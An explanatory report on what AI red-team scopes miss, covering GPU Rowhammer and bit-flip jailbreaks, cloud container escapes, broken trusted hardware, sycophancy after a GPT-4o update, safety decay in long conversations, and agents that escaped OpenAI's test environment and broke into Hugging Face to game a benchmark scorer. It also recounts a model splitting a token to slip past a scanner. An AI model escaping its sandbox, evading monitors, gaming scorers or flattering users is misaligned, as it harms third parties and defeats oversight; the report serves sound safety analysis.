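Neither of the two teams that tested the email assistant looked at its firmware or hardware. Researchers have found serious flaws in firmware and hardware generally, and in the software that isolates one cloud customer's programs from another's. Attackers have used at least one of these flaws, while others are known mainly from laboratory demonstrations.

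### Beneath the chat window

A large language model usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The GPU's memory holds the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The server that houses the GPU has other parts that few users hear about.

| Part | Its job in the email assistant | How an attacker might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | Stores the weights and runs the model | Run a program on the same GPU |
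| Server management controller | Lets administrators restart or repair a server from a distance | Connect over the network that administrators use |
| Container | Holds the assistant's software and separates it from other customers' programs | Rent space on the same machine |
| Protected memory | Encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it | Open the machine, or control the software that starts it |

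Someone who tests the assistant through a chat window or an API only exchanges text with it. The reply does not show which server produced it, what firmware that server runs, or who else is using the server, and the next message may go to a different machine. Corrupted memory might make the model produce nonsense, which a tester would notice but could not distinguish from the output of a bad model. Most flaws in hardware, firmware and cloud isolation do not affect the answers until someone exploits them.

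### A management controller under attack

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. It has its own firmware and often works even when the server is off. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that this firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. A tester who checks only the operating system may therefore find nothing wrong on a server that an intruder already controls.

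In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management software. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. It let anyone on the network bypass the login and create an administrator account. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reported that no attacks were known at the time, although the disclosure included working demonstration code.

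On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for acting on it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first flaw in a management controller to appear in the catalogue.

The listing is good evidence that attackers used the flaw, but not that they used it on servers running AI, or that any tester had left the controllers out of scope. The danger to a particular company also depends on who can reach its controllers. If administrators keep them on a separate management network, an outsider has to get into that network first. An ordinary penetration test could check whether that is possible if its scope included the network.

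### From a customer's container to the host

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, called the host. A container packages a program with the files it needs and restricts what it can see of the host. Containers share the host's operating system, so they add little overhead but are a weaker barrier than separate virtual machines. Before a container can use an NVIDIA GPU, a program on the host has to connect the two. NVIDIA supplies such a program in its Container Toolkit.

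*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. The connecting program ran with full privileges on the host but accepted some settings from the container it was preparing. A hostile customer could use those settings to make the program run the customer's code and take control of the host. On a shared GPU service, the customer could then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on the machine.

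Wiz showed that a container could use this flaw to take over its host, but did not report an attack on a real service. It reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published a security bulletin about the flaw in July, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), gives a severity score of 9.0 and includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on July 18, three days after the bulletin, so it does not rule out later attacks.

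A penetration test from the internet would probably have missed this flaw. Wiz warns that a host can be at risk even if nobody can reach it from the internet, because the hostile code arrives inside a container. Customers cannot authorise an attack on a shared host, so only the cloud provider could arrange a test that would find the flaw.

Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had shown that related weaknesses gave access to customers' data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz recommends that providers separate customers with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtual machines.

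### One wrong bit in a model's memory

Memory chips store each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and very rapidly, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card. The experiments used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

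They attacked four banks of the card's memory for 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They then ran five image-recognition models on the card and used four of those bits, one at a time, to corrupt a weight. Two of the bits each reduced the models' average accuracy from about 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two had almost no effect.

The reason is the way computers store numbers. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M. For ordinary weights, the value is:

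± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

The first bit of E is worth 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and can be so large that the numbers it is added to barely affect the result. The two harmless bits were in M, where they could change a weight by only about 6 percent.

These accuracy figures are the worst results from 50 attempts with each bit, but with one of the harmful bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of the models' accuracy on average.

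The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's model into a vulnerable part of the memory. Someone who can only chat with the email assistant can do neither. The researchers found no flipped bits on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. They noted that their attack would not work where each customer has a separate section of memory or a whole GPU, and they assumed that the card's error correction was switched off.

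### The recommended defence, a year later

Error correction stores a few extra bits with each piece of data so that the GPU can repair one wrong bit and detect two. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to turn it on (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers agreed that it would stop their attack, and found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. But they left attacks on cards with error correction to future work, so the defense had not been tested against a stronger attack.

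*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can flip more bits than error correction can repair. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to get around defences built into the memory, while GPUThor concentrates more of its reads on the rows next to its target. On an A6000 with error correction off, it produced more than 114,000 flipped bits per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, several sometimes fall in the same small piece of data, where error correction cannot repair them.

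With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one disables the GPU until it is reset, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. Three wrong bits can be worse than two because the card may correct the data wrongly without raising an alarm. The team also showed that an ordinary user's program could take full control of the machine with error correction on.

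The researchers rented the other three types of card in the study, and the cloud provider gave them no way to turn on error correction. A customer in the same position could not have followed NVIDIA's original advice. A penetration tester working for that customer could have reported the problem, but only the provider could have changed the setting.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, summarised the advice for its members, who should keep error correction on but not treat it as a complete defence, review how customers share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update does not fully solve the problem, and the attack has no CVE number.

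GPUThor's results cover four workstation cards of one generation. They do not show that the attack would work on the GPUs that large AI services generally use, which have a different kind of memory.

### Faults that change what a model does

Because a model that gets almost everything wrong is easy to notice, an attacker might prefer one that works normally but no longer refuses harmful requests. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes how to achieve this by flipping at most 25 bits in a language model's weights. The researchers searched for bits that would weaken the model's refusals and that they could flip on the hardware, then carried out the attack with Rowhammer on an A6000 GPU shared by the attacker and the victim.

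After this kind of jailbreak, the model in memory differs from the one testers examined, so even a thorough and accurate report of its refusals may no longer apply. The altered weights affect everyone who uses that copy until the operator reloads it, whereas a jailbreak prompt usually has to work again in each conversation.

An attacker can also do harm without changing the weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits to alter the tables that record which parts of a GPU's memory each program may use. Their program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory. They copied a language model's weights and another program's secret keys. They also cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero by altering one instruction in the software that does a model's arithmetic. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not have revealed this change.

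The team then used the GPU to gain full control of the machine. Error correction was off, but the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, was on. GPUBreach worked through data that NVIDIA's own driver lets the GPU change, so keeping the GPU out of the rest of memory was not enough. NVIDIA later said in its guidance on GPUThor that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit this kind of takeover. The experiment is stronger evidence than that general advice, although a stricter configuration might have done better.

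Google paid the team $600 for reporting GPUBreach. Google could not repair NVIDIA's hardware, so a small payment is understandable, but it gives researchers little reason to study a problem that several companies share.

Other researchers have studied the KV cache, where a server temporarily stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. If every request to the email assistant begins with the same standing instructions, the server can store the results for those instructions once and reuse them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) used software to simulate a single flipped bit in a shared block of this cache. The damage affected only requests that used that block, so testers whose requests used a different one might see nothing wrong.

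A server looks up where each block of the cache is stored, and *BlockJack* (November 2026) examined faults that redirect this lookup from one customer's data to another's.

These attacks remain research demonstrations. The simulated attacks are weaker evidence than attacks on real cards because an attacker may not be able to flip the specific bit that a simulation changes.

### Protected memory and its published limits

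A bank might want to use a cloud server without trusting the company that runs it. Intel and AMD make processors with trusted execution environments, which encrypt a program's memory so that even the server's administrator should not be able to read it. The processor can also sign a statement describing what is running there. Customers check this statement before sending secrets, a step called attestation. If the email assistant ran in such an environment, its cloud provider should be unable to read the mail.

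Two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, defeated this protection with an interposer, a small device fitted between a memory module and its socket. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

TEE.fail exploits the fact that when the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same. Someone who records the traffic can match repeated results to known data and work out secrets without breaking the encryption. The researchers extracted the key used for attestation from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false attestations for machines that had no protection. In one demonstration, they ran programs on an unprotected GPU while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. One of the applications they broke into was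 a front end for a language model.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the Battering RAM attack maps two memory addresses to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. The equipment costs less than $50, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. SecurityWeek reported that software and firmware updates cannot fix the weakness.

Both chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, because the 2020 technical paper for its protected memory had placed physical attacks out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about the type of overlap that Battering RAM uses. Intel also left its earlier exclusion unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025).

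This is the best-documented exclusion at this level, since customers could read about it years before the attacks. It describes what the product is meant to withstand and, unlike an exclusion in a test report, doesn't show what the makers' own testers tried. It still served the main purpose of a scope statement, because it warned customers that they would need some other defence against a person with access to the machine.

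The makers had practical reasons for this. They designed these processors for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control who can open a server. Better encryption can also limit how much memory is protected. An earlier Intel design for personal computers changed the encrypted result with every write, which prevented this kind of matching, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for a large language model. The server version supports up to a terabyte, about two thousand times as much.

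These reasons justify the exclusion only if the customer trusts everyone with physical access to the machine. Many services adopted protected memory to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own machine, in any location, as long as it passed attestation, so operators could open the case at any time. TEE.fail showed that physical attacks no longer required a laboratory and expensive equipment, contrary to what defenders of such services had argued. The hardware makers had published the exclusion, so the services bear much of the responsibility for relying on protection that the makers had not offered.

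Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines instead. Since TEE.fail, some services have started to check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Customers then have to trust the people who guard those machines, as the processor makers had assumed from the start.

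AMD also excludes some attacks that are not physical. In *TDXRay*, AMD responded to research on spying on protected programs through their patterns of memory use. It considers this a documented limit of its product and advises software developers to write code that does not reveal secrets in this way. The email assistant's programmers would have to do that, and they may never have read the processor's threat model.

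Two software attacks from 2026 are harder to dismiss as out of scope, because neither requires anyone to open the server, so guarding the building would not stop a cloud provider from using them. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation statements. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes it as a software-only attack that interferes with how the processor routes data while the machine starts. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another, which extracts a secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

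## What happens when a model is used differently from how it was tested?

A model can also fail on secure hardware that no one has broken into. Suppose the company tested its email assistant with short, businesslike requests in English. An employee who writes to it in Malay every evening for a month, often in distress, is using it in ways the testers never tried.

### Everything the model reads

A language model bases each reply on its weights and on all the text it is given, which usually includes much more than the user's latest message. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the product. It may also include earlier messages, notes saved from previous conversations and results from connected tools. If any of this text changes, the same weights can produce a different answer. An update may also change the weights.

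The language of a request can also matter, as in the Microsoft team's attack with prompts in less common languages. A test in English may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other languages.

The same answer can cause different harm depending on who reads it. A tip about skipping meals might do nothing to most readers but endanger someone with an eating disorder. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), testers usually picture a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, which leaves out the everyday vulnerabilities of ordinary users. Combining a model with tools also increases the potential harm, because tools can let it take actions such as making a payment. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, compares such combinations to household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous when mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on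 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar warning about interactions between AI agents.

### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The company's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

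OpenAI's launch checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good scores, launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

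OpenAI's A/B test involved real users in real conditions, so more realism alone would not have solved the problem. The test measured, among other things, how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI had also added those clicks to the model's training as a new reward signal, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test therefore partly measured what OpenAI had trained the model to increase. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

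This is better evidence about scoping than EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because the developer itself has named the missing test. It still doesn't prove that the test would have prevented the launch, since OpenAI had already overruled one warning and might also have launched despite a poor sycophancy score. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

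By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

New instructions can also do harm quickly. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

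Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company changed some code that fed into the chatbot and accidentally restored outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours. xAI experimented with different parts of the text and traced the behaviour to a few lines. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

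These instructions led Grok to match hate speech when a thread contained it. A tester who tried them on a post about football might have seen a lively, harmless reply. To find the fault, the tester would have needed to try the instructions on a hateful thread.

The accident may be only part of the explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had edited Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. That seems likely, since another model given the same instructions might have refused to echo the posts.

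The xAI statement does not describe what anyone tested before the code change, so it is unclear whether the instructions had been left out of a test's scope. The Grok incident does show that a test result can stop applying to a product within days. A thorough test of the model on July 6 could have been accurate about its weights and still have given no warning of its behaviour two days later.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full risk assessment of its most advanced models at least once a year, with possible smaller evaluations at "trigger points". A yearly assessment would almost certainly miss a fault that lasts 16 hours. The smaller evaluations could catch one, but only if an edit to the instructions counts as a trigger.

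### The fifty-first reply

A model's behaviour can also change within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

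*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this kind of decline in three models whose weights anyone can download. Each conversation opened with a harmful request for specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing for an answer. A separate program, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

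| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The researchers ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request. Gemma's last reply was unsafe in 85 percent of the medical conversations, so at least that share contained an unsafe reply. A test that stopped after one message would have measured a failure rate of 15 percent.

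Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the user did not simply become more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the text it reads and make further ones more likely. They are cautious about this explanation because a polite follow-up question that Llama Guard rates safe can still pursue the same harmful aim. They also used only two requests, and no person checked the labels. The results are good evidence that a first reply can mislead testers, but they do not give a failure rate for a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on.

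### Conversations without an attacker

Many people harmed in long conversations with chatbots are not trying to make the model misbehave. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from 18 people who said chatbots had contributed to delusions or other psychological harm. They gave newer models excerpts from these conversations, each ending with a user message, and scored each model's next reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love.

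When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Part of such an effect could come from the model copying its earlier bad replies, since a longer transcript contains more of them. After the researchers allowed for that, 100 extra messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similar behaviour by about 6. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with causing harm.

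Newer models did better, though progress was uneven. On the same conversations, delusional behaviour appeared in 32.3 percent of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50 percent from the later GPT-4o and 15.6 percent from GPT-5.4. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. They scored the replies with an AI judge that had agreed with human reviewers about 78 percent of the time. The test also replayed the user's original messages regardless of what the model said, so it cannot show whether a good reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

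Three other papers from early 2026 study the same kind of gradual failure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when a user keeps raising other possible explanations, a model loses confidence in its first judgement and becomes worse at recognising the right answer when the user offers it. A worried patient could do this without meaning to. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses simulated patients, in English and Chinese, to study how months of comfort might turn into dependence without any single reply that a tester would mark as wrong. Experiments in *AI Psychosis* (2026) suggest that intervening during a conversation can reduce the build-up of delusional language.

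OpenAI has reported improvements since its 2025 warning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company says an updated GPT-5 is more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in those about harming others.

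The two claims cannot describe the same test of the same model, because a score of 95 percent cannot rise by half. The later test presumably used harder cases. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent or from 20 to 30 percent.

The May update also let ChatGPT carry some information from one conversation to the next. If a user shows signs of danger, a model writes a short, temporary note, which ChatGPT can consider when the user later asks something that would otherwise seem innocent. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. In 2025, however, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Testers who start every conversation with an empty memory could therefore make a product look safer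 or more dangerous than it is.

### A hundredfold drop

Deployment can lower a risk by much more than this. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on a cybersecurity evaluation during which its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a new test to measure how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, instructions and limits.

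Later in the report, OpenAI gives a similar result from experiments it calls preliminary. It compared the harness and system prompt of Codex, its programming agent, with the shorter, more general instructions it uses when evaluating research models.

OpenAI ran the original evaluation, like its jailbreak tests, without its production safeguards to measure the models by themselves. But a test designed to reveal the most a model can do is a poor guide to how often it will misbehave for customers. OpenAI also let some of the models reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their environment.

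OpenAI does not give the rate before the drop. If a model had compromised infrastructure in 20 percent of runs, a hundredfold drop would leave 20 cases in 10,000 runs. If the starting rate were 1 percent, one case would remain. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the usual one. OpenAI does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the system prompt.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to other uses. OpenAI designed the test after the incident, around one set of hacking tasks. As with the safety instructions on claude.ai, a business that writes its own instructions may not get the same protection. Production safeguards also don't help in a laboratory that has switched them off, as the one in this incident had. Internal research is a real use of a model too, so models should also be tested under the conditions of that research.

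Grok's behavior and the hundredfold drop both depended heavily on the system prompt, which a company can edit in minutes. If a system prompt provides much of a product's safety, testers need to repeat their tests when somebody changes the prompt.

### Testing a product against its own rules

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) propose that red teams choose among these conditions by starting from the product's safety specification, a statement of what that product should and should not do. They argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour suits every product. A tool for novelists may need to describe a murder, while a maths tutor for children probably should not.

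A specification also lets testers recognise a failure. "The email assistant must not send mail outside the company until an employee approves it" is much easier to test than "The assistant must not harm anyone", and testing it involves the application code and tools as well as the model.

Wang and colleagues also ask for realistic threat models. For a chatbot, they would prioritise conversations of several messages over single prompts, because defences that stop single prompts often fail against longer conversations. In a test of a commercial service, they would limit the number of attempts, since a real company might ban an attacker. In a test of an office product, some testers should behave like ordinary employees and others like intruders. The team should report the remaining differences between the test and real use, which the paper calls the "delta".

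Wang and colleagues would also test what surrounds the product, including the staff and software that watch for abuse. A monitor that checks one message at a time may miss harm that builds up over fifty messages, so they want red teams to try to complete a harmful task without the monitor detecting it.

The paper also warns against trusting scores. If a red team tries one jailbreak and it works, the model's failure rate is 100 percent. Adding 99 jailbreaks that don't work lowers the rate to 1 percent, although the model is just as vulnerable.

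A good specification alone would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification cannot cover threats that emerge after it is written, so they ask testers to look beyond it as well.

A harder problem is that the company usually writes the specification. Wang and colleagues note that a business may profit from a chatbot that is fun and addictive, even if it is unhealthy for some users. Such a chatbot could pass every test against the company's specification. The paper discusses judging all products by a common standard of harm instead, but people disagree about what that standard should contain.

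### Bringing in the public

One response is to let people outside the company help decide what counts as a failure. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-house teams are often too similar to one another and tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the ones users would choose. It describes three public exercises from late 2024, all organised with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence.

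The first exercise was part of a NIST pilot programme and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 best performers for a second exercise at a security conference. Two teams attacked office products from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for planning attacks. The third exercise, run with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

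According to Kennedy and colleagues, the Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks and identified problems that the government is now pursuing. Their short paper does not give failure rates for any of the three exercises, so it is weak evidence that the public finds flaws that professional testers miss. Choosing the best performers for the second exercise also favoured people who were good at breaking models but may have no special knowledge of office work.

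Knowledge of the setting could matter more than the number of testers, and people can contribute it without knowing how to write a jailbreak. A payroll clerk testing the email assistant would know which requests to change bank details are routine at the end of the month, and so how a fraudster might word a fake one. A Malay speaker might notice that a polite translation had turned a refusal into a vague yes.

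In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are supportive of public red-teaming events but less satisfied with the current ones. They interviewed 26 people, observed three public exercises, and found that such events help people learn how AI fails, but that participants can only test existing systems and have little say in what gets built. They want red teams to examine the organisation behind a model as well. The GPT-4o case supports this, because no prompt would have revealed how OpenAI would weigh its testers' doubts against a successful A/B test.

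### More uses than anyone can test

Developers can fairly reply that they can never test every use. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites the large and growing range of applications as one reason managing AI risks differs from managing risks in fields such as aerospace.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. A developer that wanted to try 5 system prompts, 20 languages, 4 conversation lengths, memory on and off, and 10 sets of tools would have 5 × 20 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 8,000 combinations. Testing each with 100 conversations would require 800,000 conversations, and another 800,000 after every update. Software could run them, but people could read only a small sample, and the combinations still don't account for differences among users.

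OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the same argument from experience. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations had missed. In one case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never scanned the whole token. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access.

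This is a convincing case for releasing a model gradually and being ready to withdraw it, but a less convincing excuse for not testing uses the developer already knows about. OpenAI could have thought of sycophancy without imagining 8,000 combinations, because its staff had been discussing it, and people were having long conversations with ChatGPT well before August 2025.

A gradual release also works only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group's approval helped persuade the company to launch it. When the measurements miss a problem, users have to discover it themselves, and some may be in no condition to recognise it.

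## What happens when the test environment is itself left untested?

Developers often switch off a model's safeguards during a test to learn its full capabilities. The test environment then has to prevent any harm. It consists of the computers, networks and services the model runs on, including whatever is supposed to isolate it. If the test measures hacking, the environment is also the first thing the model could hack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

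### The package repository

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had switched off its production filters against dangerous hacking.

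Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, a repository program made by JFrog, on its own research network and let the agents use it. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for them. This made it part of the barrier, but it was also a machine that could reach the internet and that the agents could reach.

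The agents found flaws in the repository that let them send requests through it to the public internet. The weakness resembled the one Microsoft's testers found in a video program, except that these requests left a private network instead of entering one. Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take over some of its production machines and download four private code repositories.

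METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Some of the tasks probably had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. The agents attacked a real company to pass a test. OpenAI describes them as looking for answers online, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from their written reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

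### Warnings from May to July

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, but agents had been misusing the repository for about two months before it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository; began leaving notes for one another in it | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the repository | An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at about this time |
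| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the repository | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Used the repository so heavily that it became unavailable | Found the takeover, removed the compromised copy and brought a rebuilt one online |
| July 7 | | Resumed its hacking evaluations |
| July 8–9 | Reached the internet again | |
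| July 11–13 | Compromised Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own network | Followed up a new alert, stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to Hugging Face |

The first attempt, on May 8, occurred during training on a spreadsheet task, not during a hacking test. The task included links that the agent could not open, and it tried to reach them through the repository. A few days later, another agent left a note in the repository asking others for a missing file.

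By June 27, the responders knew that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The agents had already demonstrated much of the route, so the responders did not need a red team to find it. It is therefore hard to blame the on-call staff's advice to let the run continue on the scope of any test. That advice resembles the decision by leaders at the organisation CISA tested in 2024 to give a known flaw low priority.

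Stopping the run on June 27 might only have delayed the attack, since OpenAI stopped its evaluations in July and then resumed them with the same general design. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not grasped the importance of the message board by then. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until July 20, a week after the last compromise. That day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service.

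### Which exclusion mattered?

OpenAI does not describe the scope of any earlier security test of this environment, so testers may have left the repository out, or they may have examined it and missed the flaws.

OpenAI says it built the controls to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little information about what a model did on the network. It weighed security against usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". The risks it lists do not include an agent taking over the repository or hundreds of agents sharing what they had learned.

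OpenAI probably thought of the repository as part of the boundary, not as something agents would attack. This is an inference, but the company's plans support it. OpenAI intends to test supporting services and how its infrastructure is configured, instead of relying solely on tests of individual systems or controls, which suggests that earlier tests were narrower. It describes the new work as building on its existing red teaming, so some testing was already in place.

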